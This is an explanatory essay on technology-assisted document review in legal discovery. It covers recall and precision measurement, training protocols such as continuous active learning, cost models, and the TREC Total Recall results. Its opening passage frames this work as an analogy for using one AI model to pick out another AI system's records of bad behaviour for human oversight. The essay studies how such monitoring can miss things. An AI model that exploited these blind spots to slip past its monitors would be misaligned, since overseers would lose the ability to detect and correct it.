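# Whether the quality of AI-assisted oversight depends on the tool or on the workflow around it

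## What legal document review is and how its quality is measured

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit at which one party's lawyers search its files for documents that the other party has requested. In the United States, it is part of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The requesting party describes what it wants, for example every document about a certain kind of transaction, and the responding party hands over what it finds. A document that falls within the request is *responsive*. Because a large company's files run to millions of emails, many responding parties now use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software uses human judgments or instructions to rank or classify the documents so that people don't have to read them all.

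People who use AI to oversee AI face a similar task. An AI system working at scale leaves more records of its actions than anyone can read, so its overseers may use a second model to select records for review. Records of bad behaviour may be rare, the overseers do not see what the search missed, and the organisation running the search may own the system under suspicion. Lawyers have worked under such conditions for decades, and researchers have measured how the results vary with the software and the procedure around it.

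### One side asks and the other searches

Discovery gives each side reason to suspect the other. The responding party knows its own files and has no wish to find an email that could lose it the case, and the requesting party sees only the documents it is given. But the requesting party can also use a broad request to put pressure on the responding party, since answering it may cost more than the dispute is worth.

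US court rules discourage both needless expense and incomplete answers, according to *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), an article by the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack that courts have often relied on. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that a request or response is not meant to harass or to run up costs. Rule 37 treats an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. The Federal Judicial Center's *Technology-Assisted Review for Discovery Requests* (2017), a pocket guide for judges, lists factors for deciding whether a search using technology-assisted review (TAR) counts as a reasonable inquiry.

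Document review can cost millions of dollars. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) describes the review that followed when the Department of Justice asked for documents about Verizon's purchase of MCI, a rival telephone company. Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, and removing duplicates left 1.6 million. Reviewing these took 225 attorneys about four months, working seven days a week, and cost $13.6 million, or roughly $8.50 a document. Verizon handed over 176,440 items. Review remains the most expensive part of discovery, according to WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026).

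### One review from collection to production

In 2009 a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada, including Cormack, carried out a technology-assisted review for the Legal Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods run by a US government standards institute. Grossman and Cormack later described the review's steps in detail. The organisers of the track wrote a mock complaint against a company and supplied 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy trader. One of their requests was for everything about fantasy football, gambling on football and related activities.

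The team started with a ready-made collection of documents. In a real case, the work would have begun earlier, with deciding whose files to collect and often filtering them by keyword. The team could ask questions to a senior lawyer, who had the final say on what the request covered. Its members then ran ordinary searches and judged each result with a mouse click. Over the four requests it took on, the team judged about 12,500 documents, at about 22 seconds each.

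Those judgments trained a classifier that the team had originally built to filter spam. The classifier scored every document by how likely it was to be responsive, and the reviewers read the unread documents in order of score, highest first, spending about three seconds on each. This method is an early form of continuous active learning (CAL), one of several rules for choosing which documents people judge next. The team occasionally returned to ordinary searching to add or correct judgments.

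The team estimated what proportion of documents at each score level were responsive, then chose the cut-off it expected to do best on TREC's measure. For the football request, its members had by then read 34,446 documents, about 4% of the collection, and they produced 23,252, all of which a human had looked at. In a live case, the lawyers would also have withheld privileged documents, such as advice from counsel, and might have sampled the discarded documents to check for responsive ones they had missed. TREC's assessors estimated that the team had found 76.1% of the responsive documents, and that 90.7% of what it produced was responsive. All four reviews together took about 118 hours.

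### The measures

Those two percentages are recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found, and precision, the share of the documents it picked out that are responsive. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the whole collection that is responsive, because when responsive documents are rare, it is harder to find them without also picking up many others. Prevalence is usually low. Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* used eight matters in its experiments, with prevalence ranging from 0.25% to 3.92%.

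Take a collection of 100,000 documents of which 1,000 are responsive, a prevalence of 1%, and four invented reviews of it:

| Review | Picked out | Responsive among them | Responsive missed | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 900 | 700 | 300 | 70% | 78% | 74% | 99.50% |
| Broad | 3,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 30% | 45% | 97.80% |
| Narrow | 250 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 80% | 32% | 99.15% |
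| Picks out nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 99.00% |

Accuracy is the share of all documents, responsive or not, that the review labelled correctly. Because so few documents are responsive, accuracy mostly reflects the easy work of rejecting the others. A reviewer who marked every document "not responsive" without reading any would score 99%, higher than the broad review, which found nine in ten of the responsive documents. The same problem occurs with real data. Roitblat and colleagues had two human teams and two commercial systems reclassify Verizon's documents, and each agreed with the original review on between 72% and 84% of them. The original reviewers had marked fewer than 10% as responsive, so marking every document "not responsive" would have matched their labels about 90% of the time.

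F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision). It stays close to the lower of the two, so 40% recall and 60% precision give 48%, but it doesn't show which one is low. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite an airline antitrust case in which one defendant produced 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive. The production had 97% recall and 17% precision, which gives an F1 of 29%. A production with 20% recall and 72% precision would have the same F1 to within about two points, but it would be missing most of the responsive documents.

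Recall also depends on who decides what is responsive, since competent lawyers disagree. Researchers therefore score a review against a reference set of judgments, called a "gold standard", and the choice of reference can affect the score more than the review itself does. One of the human teams in the Verizon study had a recall of 48.8% measured against the original review. Grossman and Cormack calculated a recall of 77.1% for the same team when the reference was the consensus of the two human teams, with a senior Verizon lawyer settling their disagreements. The second reference is biased in the team's favor because the team's own decisions went into it, but the team's labels were the same in both calculations. A claim of "70% recall" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose judgments it rests on and which stages of the review it covers.

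### What the lawyers thought they had found

Precision is easy to observe because the searcher has the retrieved documents, but recall is not. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how badly people can misjudge recall. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them, on just under 40,000 documents from the defence of a corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, describes the case as a $237 million suit over delays and cost overruns in building the San Francisco area's rail system, though later summaries tend to call it a train accident case.

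Two lawyers from the defence wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned them into queries. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had satisfied the request, meaning that the lawyer judged it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew samples from groups of unretrieved documents that nearly matched the original queries, because too few documents in the whole collection were relevant to any one request for a random sample to be useful. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests used for measurement, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.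 The 20% average is an upper estimate because it does not account for relevant documents outside the sampled groups.

The searches failed mainly because relevant documents used different words from the queries. Queries about an accident used the word "accident", while people who might be to blame had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". "Trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck", and the researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names. Adding required words to a query made it miss more relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's illustration, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one word and a 50% chance of thinking of another, and relevant documents contain those words 70% and 60% of the time. If the query requires both words, the chance of retrieving a given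 relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or under 13%.

The lawyers saw none of this, only screen after screen of useful documents. Blair attributes their confidence to how easily they found something. Blair also warns that evaluators can fool themselves in the same way, and that "a sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," because someone who looks half-heartedly for missed documents will find few and report high recall.

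Blair and Maron blamed the software rather than the people using it. They conceded that some combination of words would in principle have retrieved the right documents, but argued that software is inadequate if users have to discover that combination themselves. They also had the lawyers run the searches for five of the requests. Recall averaged 15.2% for the lawyers and 10.7% for the paralegals. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with five requests could hardly have detected anything but a huge effect. According to Grossman and Cormack, the computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have raised recall, with some loss of precision, by writing broader queries or using the program's ranking function.

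Both sides have a point, but neither the software nor the searchers' skill explains a further weakness: the decision to stop searching rested on a lawyer's impression. A targeted check of the unretrieved documents, like the one Blair and Maron ran afterwards, would not have improved the queries, but it would have shown the lawyers that they were missing most of the evidence.

### The first comparisons with reading everything

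For years lawyers treated a human reading of every document as the standard that software had to meet. Roitblat and colleagues tested this on the Verizon files. Two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread the same 5,000 documents, and two commercial systems classified the whole collection. Measured against the original review, the human teams had recall of 48.8% and 53.9%, and the systems 45.8% and 52.7%. The systems had higher precision, at 27% and 29% against 20% and 18% for the teams. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the systems did at least as well as a second human review. However, one system had learned in part from the human teams' adjudicated answers, and the original review used as the benchmark was done by 225 tired attorneys.

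Grossman and Cormack used a better standard, from the 2009 TREC exercise, in which participants could appeal the assessors' judgments to the senior lawyer. They compared five technology-assisted reviews, four by Waterloo and one by the San Francisco firm H5, with manual review by law students and professional reviewers. The assisted reviews averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for the manual ones. The gap in precision was highly significant, but the gap in recall was not significant. On average, people in the assisted reviews read 1.9% of the collection. On two of the requests, Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the manual reviewers had rejected, and judged only 4% of those errors to be arguable.

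The article achieved its aim of refuting the belief that reading everything is always best, but it did not show that buying TAR software gives such results. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to do well, and one was Cormack's own. In their 2020 chapter, they write that most of the TAR methods tested at TREC did worse. The two successful teams also had little technology in common. Waterloo used machine learning, while H5 had linguists and subject experts write large numbers of very precise queries. Each team entered a complete package of software, people and procedure, so its scores can't be attributed to any one part.

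### Taking the package apart

Answering that means changing one part at a time. A review has at least eight parts, or layers:

| Layer | What it settles | Tool or workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | How judged documents become scores for the rest | Tool |
| Product defaults | The settings and document queue that a buyer gets without changing anything | Tool, with the exception below |
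| Pre-filtering | Whose files to search, and which documents a keyword or date filter removes first | Workflow |
| Training protocol | Which documents people judge in order to teach the classifier | Workflow |
| People | Who runs the software, who judges, and with what guidance | Workflow |
| Stopping rule | When to stop reading | Workflow |
| Validation | How to estimate what the review missed | Workflow |
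| Disclosure | What the responding party tells the requesting party about all this | Workflow |

The tool is the software product as delivered, including its classifier and default settings. The workflow is everything that people decide around the classifier. The two overlap in the default queue, which sets the order in which reviewers see documents. Suppose a product always serves the highest-ranked unread document next by default. A team that accepts this setting has adopted a training protocol, perhaps without noticing. If the result is good, two people may agree on every measurement, but one will credit the product and the other will credit the protocol, which a different product might run equally well after a change of settings. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Grossman and Cormack (2013) complained in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* that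 people used the same terms, including "seed sets", for different things.

The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023) reports that, since its first edition in 2017, judges have had to deal with more complex questions about method, metrics and validation.

Responsive documents missed at one stage of a review don't reach the next, so the losses compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword filter, a classifier and a team of reviewers that each catch 70% of the responsive documents reaching them. Of 1,000 responsive documents, 700 get through the filter, 490 the classifier and 343 the reviewers, so the recall of the whole review is 34%. If each stage caught 85%, overall recall would be 61%, and dropping the filter would raise it to 72%. A party that reports only the classifier's recall can therefore make a poor production look good.

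The question is how much recall and precision change, for a given amount of human reading, when one layer is held fixed and another is changed. The effect of changing any layer depends on the state of the others. If there is no filter and the reviewers make no mistakes, improving the classifier's recall from 70% to 85% finds 150 more of the 1,000 relevant documents. If a filter has already lost 30% of those documents and the reviewers miss 30% of the relevant ones they see, the same improvement finds about 74 more.

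## One classifier under different training protocols

A classifier learns only from the documents that people judge for it, so the training protocol, the rule for choosing those documents, could matter as much as the algorithm. Researchers can isolate the protocol's effect more easily than that of most other parts of the workflow. They take a collection that people have already judged, keep the algorithm fixed, and rerun the review under each protocol.

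### Three protocols

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman compared three protocols. In simple passive learning, the classifier has no influence on which documents people judge. The usual version relies on random samples:

1. Reviewers judge a random sample of the collection.
2. The classifier learns from those judgments and scores every other document.
3. If the ranking looks poor, reviewers judge another random sample, and the classifier learns again from everything judged so far.
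4. When the ranking looks good enough, training ends, and reviewers read the highest-scoring documents.

Simple active learning uses the classifier's scores to pick the training documents:

1. Reviewers judge a seed set, which may come from a keyword search, a random sample or both.
2. The classifier learns from the judgments and scores the rest.
3. Reviewers judge the documents whose scores fall nearest the line between responsive and non-responsive, which are the ones the classifier is least sure of. This is uncertainty sampling.
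4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until more training no longer seems worth the cost. Reviewers then read the highest-scoring documents.

Continuous active learning (CAL) has no separate training stage:

1. Reviewers judge a seed set, typically from a keyword search.
2. The classifier learns from the judgments and scores the rest.
3. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents that nobody has judged yet. Researchers call this relevance feedback.
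4. The new judgments join the training set, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the team has found enough responsive documents.

Simple active learning aims to build the best classifier for a given amount of training, and borderline documents improve the classifier most. CAL aims to put responsive documents in front of reviewers as early as possible. Each CAL classifier only has to pick the next batch before a new one replaces it.

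Both simple protocols require someone to decide when to stop training. Lawyers call this point "stabilization," when another batch of judgments would improve the classifier too little to justify the reading. Teams usually look for it by judging a random sample and checking whether a measure such as F1 has stopped rising, but the sample takes time to read and gives only a rough estimate. A team that stops too early has to read far down a poor ranking, and one that stops too late has spent its time on borderline documents. CAL avoids the decision because the classifier keeps learning as long as people keep reading. The team still has to decide when to stop reading, but it can see how many responsive documents each new batch contains.

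### Eight matters and one algorithm

Cormack and Grossman took four matters from the 2009 TREC exercise on Enron's files and four from real legal proceedings. The collections ranged from about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents. Every protocol used the same algorithm, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. The features were also the same. The program cut the start of each document into overlapping four-character fragments and recorded which were present. The researchers did not tune anything for individual matters. Reviewers judged 1,000 documents per round.

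The simulated reviewer was a stored set of judgments. For the TREC matters, these came from the Waterloo team's 2009 submissions, and for the legal matters, from whoever first reviewed the documents. They contained mistakes, as real judgments do. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents marked as responsive were responsive. The study measured each review's recall against a separate gold standard.

The outcome was the number of documents people had to read, in training and review together, to reach 75% recall. The table gives this number in thousands. For the simple protocols, it depends on when training stopped, so the table has columns for 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 training documents, and for the training size that was best in hindsight.

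| Matter | CAL | Active, 2,000 | Active, 5,000 | Active, 8,000 | Active, best | Passive, 2,000 | Passive, 5,000 | Passive, 8,000 | Passive, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 6 | 237 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 284 | 331 | 164 | 56 |
| 202 | 11 | 34 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 47 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| 203 | 6 | 43 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 521 | 331 | 154 | 99 |
| 207 | 11 | 55 | 23 | 13 | 13 | 103 | 50 | 36 | 35 |
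| A | 11 | 210 | 42 | 12 | 12 | 502 | 326 | 204 | 85 |
| B | 8 | 119 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 142 | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| D | 18 | 60 | 54 | 53 | 18 | 55 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

Matter 201 was a request for documents about "prepay" commodity transactions. Continuous active learning (CAL) needed 6,000 documents. With the same software, simple active learning needed 237,000, about a third of the collection, if training stopped at 2,000 documents, but only 7,000 if it stopped at 5,000. Passive learning needed 56,000 even with the best training size.

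CAL beat passive learning on all eight matters, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two were equally good. Even with its best training size, passive learning took 1.8 to 16.5 times as much reading as CAL, with a median of almost three.

Simple active learning came closer to CAL. At its best training size, it required at most 25% more reading than CAL, and it tied on two matters. But a real team would not know the best size in advance. Training on 2,000 documents was the best of the three choices for Matter C but a very poor one for Matter A, and for Matter D all three sizes required about three times as much reading as CAL. CAL's main advantage is therefore that the team doesn't have to guess the training size.

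Cormack and Grossman explain why a wrong guess creates so much extra work. Uncertainty sampling uses up the documents with middling scores during training, so the remaining ones mostly have high or low scores. Recall climbs quickly while reviewers read the high-scoring documents, then almost stops rising. If it levels off below the target, reviewers have to search a huge number of low-scoring documents for the remaining responsive ones.

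### Two examples in a thousand

In the main experiment, the seed set for CAL was 1,000 documents chosen at random from those that matched a simple keyword search. Cormack and Grossman also tried choosing 1,000 at random from the whole collection. This added at most about 4,000 documents to the number reviewers had to read on seven matters, but on Matter 203, which concerned whether Enron had met its financial forecasts, it raised the total from 6,000 to 637,000.

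Only 0.25% of the documents in Matter 203 were responsive, and the random seed set contained two of them. With so few examples, the CAL classifier could not rank responsive documents near the top, so reviewers found few new ones to train it on. Reviewers reading the collection in random order, with no classifier, would have expected to reach 75% recall after about 543,000 documents, and CAL needed more than that. Simple active learning failed in the same way and needed 614,000 documents.

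The sample was typical, since at that prevalence more than half of all random samples of 1,000 would contain two responsive documents or fewer. About 3.4% of the documents that matched the keyword search were responsive, so a seed set of 1,000 from that search would contain around 34 responsive documents.

Prevalence doesn't fully explain the difference, though. It was only slightly higher in Matter 201, at 0.34%, and the random seed set did no harm there. In *TARexp*, a paper about software for running such simulations, Yang and Lewis (2022) warn that results vary strongly with the starting documents and random numbers, and recommend many runs on many topics. The 637,000 figure comes from one random seed set, so it shows that CAL can fail this badly but not how often it does.

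Some lawyers favor choosing training documents at random, arguing that a keyword search finds only documents resembling the query and could leave the classifier unable to recognize other kinds of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples can miss some kinds too. Suppose a collection has a million emails, 10,000 of them relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, 1,000 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but only about one relevant spreadsheet, and often none. The classifier might then learn that spreadsheets are irrelevant.

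They also find it hard to imagine that bias from the seed set would last through a whole CAL review. The results from Matter C give this some support. The keyword search there matched only 26% of the relevant documents, but CAL reached 75% recall within 4,000 documents, so it must have found many that the search had missed.

Keywords also helped passive learning. Cormack and Grossman tried using them to choose the first 1,000 training documents and to choose the whole training set, and each version did better than the other on four matters. Even the better version for each matter took about 1.5 to 6 times as much reading as CAL.

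### How far the 2014 result reaches

To check whether the result depended on the algorithm, Cormack and Grossman repeated most of the experiments with logistic regression, another standard method, and got similar results. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each feature as independent of the others, did worse overall, but the three protocols ranked in the same order. The paper gives no figures for these runs, so readers can't compare the loss from a weaker algorithm with the loss from a weaker protocol.

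The simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same label, whereas a person's judgment can depend on what they have just read. Cormack and Grossman suspect that this dependence would help CAL, because its reviewers see many responsive documents early and learn what they look like, but they did not test it. The choice of training labels may also have biased the result. On the four TREC matters, the labels came from a team that had used an early form of CAL, so under any protocol the classifier could learn little about the kinds of documents that method tended to miss.

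Responsive documents were rare in all eight matters, and Cormack and Grossman expect CAL's lead to shrink, though not vanish, where more than 10% of documents are responsive. They also have a stake in the result because they have registered or applied for trademarks on the names "Continuous Active Learning" and "CAL" and filed patents on related methods.

### When training documents cost more to read

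The 2014 experiment counted every document as the same amount of effort. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) drops that assumption. Each judgment on a training document affects how the classifier ranks many others, so some firms want senior lawyers to review the training documents. Those lawyers may bill up to $1,000 an hour, while the contract attorneys who read the rest may cost about $40 an hour.

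The paper distinguishes two kinds of workflow. In a one-phase workflow such as CAL, every document that people read also trains the classifier. In a two-phase workflow, training stops at some point and people then read down the final ranking. For a review that trains on *t* batches of *b* documents each and then reads until it reaches its recall target, the total cost is:

Cost = αₚQₜ + αₙ(bt − Qₜ) + βₚ(Q − Qₜ) + βₙ(ρₜ − Q + Qₜ)

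Here α is the cost of reading a document in the first phase and β the cost in the second. The subscript *p* marks responsive documents and *n* non-responsive ones. Q is the number of responsive documents needed to reach the target, and Qₜ is the number found during training. People must then read ρₜ more documents from the top of the ranking to find the remaining Q − Qₜ. If training alone reaches the target, the last two terms disappear. If responsive and non-responsive documents cost the same to read, the formula simplifies to αbt + βρₜ.

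In one of the paper's examples, people look for a category of news article in batches of 200, always reading the top-ranked documents, with a target of 80% recall. A one-phase review reaches the target after about 20 batches, or 4,000 documents. If every document costs one unit to review, the total cost is 4,000 units, and switching to a second phase earlier would not reduce it meaningfully.

If training documents cost ten units each and the others still cost one, the one-phase review costs 40,000 units. The cheapest option is to stop training after nine batches, which costs about 23,600 units, or 41% less. The nine batches account for 18,000 of those units and the second phase for the other 5,600. The client pays less even though people read about 7,400 documents instead of 4,000.

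At these prices, another training batch costs as much as reading 2,000 documents in the second phase, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens that phase by more than 2,000 documents. Early batches may do so, but the gains shrink as the classifier improves. When all documents cost the same, the team should keep training, because the next 200 documents cost no more to read in training than in the second phase, and the classifier can learn from them.

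Yang and colleagues compared training protocols for one classifier, logistic regression, in more than 2,600 simulated reviews of news articles and of emails to and from former Florida governor Jeb Bush. When reviewing a training document cost the same as reviewing any other, a one-phase review of top-ranked documents cost 10% to 20% less than a two-phase review trained by uncertainty sampling. When reviewing a training document cost ten times as much, the two-phase review was 22% to 40% cheaper. They call claims that one-phase relevance feedback is always superior "simply incorrect".

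CAL, though, both trains on the top-ranked documents and keeps training throughout the review. The results are mainly evidence against continuous training. When training was expensive, reviews that trained on top-ranked documents and then switched to a second phase cost 36% to 47% less than one-phase reviews, and on average they also cost less than two-phase reviews with uncertainty sampling. Results varied widely by topic. On the full news collection, uncertainty sampling cut the cost by 46% for common topics of medium difficulty, but it made easy, rare topics about two and a half times as expensive.

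The savings also assume that the team stops training at exactly the right batch, which brings back the problem of stabilization. The range of near-optimal stopping points narrows as training gets more expensive, and its position depends on how hard the topic is. A team that can't find that range may do better with CAL even when prices favour a two-phase workflow.

Interested parties wrote this paper too. Lewis worked for an e-discovery company and co-wrote the 1994 paper that researchers cite for uncertainty sampling. But the central point is simple arithmetic, and some real agreements make the price difference extreme. Under a model agreement from the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, nobody checks the classifier's decisions on responsiveness in the second phase, so reading there costs very little.

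### Newer classifiers

The algorithms in these experiments are old, and better ones might need less careful training. But active learning's broad advantage has held up. Teijema, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale simulation study of active learning models for systematic reviews*, ran more than 29,000 simulated searches for medical and other research papers, with up to 92 combinations of classifier and text features. Active learning beat reading in random order every time. Random order is easier to beat than passive learning, which also uses a classifier to rank the documents once training ends.

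The choice between top-ranked and uncertain documents is less stable. *Goldilocks* (Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) compared logistic regression with BERT, a neural network already trained on English text from books and Wikipedia. *A Reproducibility Study of Goldilocks* (Mao, Koopman and Zuccon, 2024) repeated the work. The table shows R-precision, which is the share of relevant documents among the top R in the ranking, where R is the number of relevant documents in the collection. The BERT figures are for models trained with five passes over the collection before the review began.

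| Collection and classifier | Original, top-ranked | Original, uncertain | Repeat, top-ranked | Repeat, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, logistic regression | 79% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| News, BERT | 76% | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Emails, logistic regression | 90% | 86% | 89% | 87% |
| Emails, BERT | 81% | 81% | 71% | 63% |

Logistic regression did better when trained on top-ranked documents in all four comparisons. BERT did better when trained on uncertain ones for news, but the two experiments gave conflicting results for emails. The best way to train therefore depends partly on the classifier. The classifier also mattered more than the selection rule in this table. Replacing logistic regression with BERT changed the result by up to 23 points, while changing the selection rule changed it by no more than 7. Neither experiment included passive learning, where Cormack and Grossman had found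 the largest gap.

BERT was not a safer choice than logistic regression. Yang and colleagues found that it cut the cost of reviewing news by 10% to 15% when training documents were expensive, but cost more than logistic regression on emails. It also needed about 18 hours of computing for each review, while logistic regression needed less than half a minute. Mao and colleagues confirmed that BERT performed poorly on emails. They also found that a version built on biomedical text worked for medical papers without the extra passes over the collection.

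Uncertainty sampling can do worse than random selection. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained one neural network in nine ways on topics with a prevalence of about 1%. They trained each version on 1,100 documents and ran every test 25 times. Compared with random selection, uncertainty sampling raised F1 from 52% to 69% on news articles but lowered it from 13% to 5% on hate speech directed at religious groups.

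The researchers also tested whether a classifier recovers from a biased seed set. In one experiment, all the hate speech in the seed set was about Muslims. Recall for hate speech about other religions was 2% with uncertainty sampling, 17% with random selection and 55% with a method that picks the documents least like those already judged. Uncertainty sampling rarely selected hate speech about other religions because the network confidently classified it as not hate speech. On news articles, however, nearly every method overcame the bias.

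Silcock and Löwe did not test top-ranked selection, and they wanted a good classifier rather than a complete set of documents. But CAL also relies on the classifier's scores, so it could have the same weakness. Cormack and Grossman's confidence that the bias would fade may be justified only where relevant documents are fairly easy to recognise.

Sometimes the protocol makes little difference to the classifier. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs, simulated four ways of choosing which CVs to label. After 24 labels, three methods were within 0.005 of each other on the audit's measure of model quality, and uncertainty sampling trailed by 0.04. Yet uncertainty sampling was the only method that never dropped a relevant CV, while random labelling dropped 3% to 4% of them.

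Uncertainty sampling also kept one of the tool's built-in safeguards switched on throughout. The tool mixes in scores from a model that has seen no labels whenever one class makes up less than 20% of the labelled CVs, and the set chosen by uncertainty sampling was always that unbalanced. A training protocol can thus change how a product behaves even when its settings stay the same.

Generative AI tools need no training documents, because a user describes in a prompt what to look for. The law firm Redgrave tested one from Relativity, an e-discovery company, on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. It reported 88% recall, against 64% for Relativity's older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two tools had worked under different rules. Contract reviewers had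 the final say on every document that the older tool selected, and nobody checked the selections of the generative one. Those reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert judging the results considered responsive. Under the same rule, the gap reverses:

| Who has the final say | Older tool, recall | Generative tool, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers | 64% | 60% |
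| The tool | 97% | 88% |

The older tool's 97% is less impressive than it looks because the tool selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and fewer than one in ten of those were responsive. Cormack and Grossman also ran their own methods on the data. When contract reviewers decided which documents were responsive, CAL found more responsive documents than either tool for the same amount of reading. When the software decided, a variant of CAL that learned from 2,000 of the reviewers' judgments roughly matched the generative tool.

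The comparison covers one case and one set of prompts, and the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so differences of a few points mean little. But letting the contract reviewers overrule the software lowered measured recall by 33 points for the older tool and 28 for the generative one, while the two tools never differed by more than 9 points under the same rule about who had the final say.

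## How much the operators and reviewers matter

The contract reviewers who overruled the software in Redgrave's test were doing one of three jobs people do in a review. An operator directs the search by writing queries, choosing the first documents and deciding when to train the classifier and when to stop. Reviewers judge documents, and the classifier learns from their judgments. Someone also makes the final decision about whether a document goes to the other side. One lawyer can do all of this, and in continuous active learning (CAL) a single click often both trains the classifier and determines what happens to the document. But the jobs require different skills, and researchers have measured them in different ways.

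### Expert searchers against an automatic baseline

The best evidence on operators comes from TREC's Total Recall Track, which ran in 2015 and 2016. Each team searched for documents on a topic and submitted them one at a time to a server, which immediately returned a stored judgment of whether the document was relevant (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*). The server's answers stood in for a human reviewer, so every team trained on the same judgments. The main collection in 2016 was about 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, and its 34 topics included bottled water, slot machines and the 2000 election recount.

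Teams could submit a fully automatic run or let people search and read as they liked. Two commercial teams chose the second option. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes the blog *e-Discovery Team*, led one, with four search specialists from the e-discovery company Kroll Ontrack. Catalyst, another e-discovery company, entered the other. The organizers also supplied an automatic baseline, a CAL program that needs only the collection, a short description of the topic and the server's judgments. Grossman and Cormack, who coordinated the track, had built the baseline, as NIST's *Proceedings* record.

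The main score was R-precision, which is the recall a team had reached after submitting as many documents as there were relevant ones. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports average scores over the 34 topics of 0.71 for the baseline, 0.67 for Losey's team and 0.51 for Catalyst. The gap between the baseline and Losey's team could be due to chance, but Catalyst scored significantly lower than both.

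However, the scores did not count all the reading. The rules required teams to submit every document when they read it, but Losey's team read more than a hundred documents per topic before it began submitting, and held back those it considered irrelevant. On a topic about a trademark dispute over Bacardi rum, it read 83 documents and submitted the 38 it thought were relevant. The server marked 33 of these as relevant. There were 38 relevant documents in all, so the team scored 33/38, or 0.87. After 83 submissions, which is the same amount of reading, the baseline and Catalyst had each found 37 of the 38 relevant documents.

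Grossman and colleagues could not remove the benefit of the early reading, so they gave the other runs an equal allowance by measuring recall after *R* + *H* − *h* documents. Here *R* is the number of relevant documents, *H* is the number that Losey's team read beforehand, and *h* is how many of those were relevant. This raised the baseline to 0.79 and Catalyst to 0.61, while Losey's team stayed at 0.67. The baseline's lead was now statistically significant.

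*e-Discovery Team at TREC 2016 Total Recall Track*, by Losey, Sullivan and colleagues, gives a very different account of the same work. One person handled each topic, combining keyword and similarity searches with Kroll's classifier and deciding when to retrain it. The team spent 234 hours on the 34 topics, or just under seven hours each on average. The team reports that it found 34,723 relevant documents by reading 6,957. On the topic of Florida's investments in the company Movie Gallery, which was full of form letters, one lawyer found 5,945 relevant documents by reading 66.

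The two sides counted effort differently. The track treated every submission as a document that a reviewer had to judge, while the team counted only the documents its own people read before submitting. The team's count suits a party willing to hand over documents nobody has read, but even then it leaves out the server's judgments, which the team could use for training.

Losey and colleagues also objected that many of the official judgments were wrong. On the bottled water topic, the official assessors had marked 1,090 documents as relevant, but the team thought only 123 were. At the point where the team would have stopped searching, its recall on that topic was 7% by the official judgments and 78% by its own. Across all topics, using the team's judgments raised its recall from 75% to 88%, although Losey's blog post, e-Discovery Team (2017), gives the higher figure as 92%.

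The team says it accepted the official view in close cases, and Losey, a lifelong Florida resident, knew the emails well. But the people who had run the searches also wrote the new answers, after seeing the official ones.

In reply, Grossman and colleagues obtained the team's judgments and rescored the runs against them. They also used judgments from three other assessors, who had each read a sample of 50 documents per topic.

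| Judgments and measure | Baseline | Losey's team | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official judgments | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Official judgments, adjusted for early reading | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
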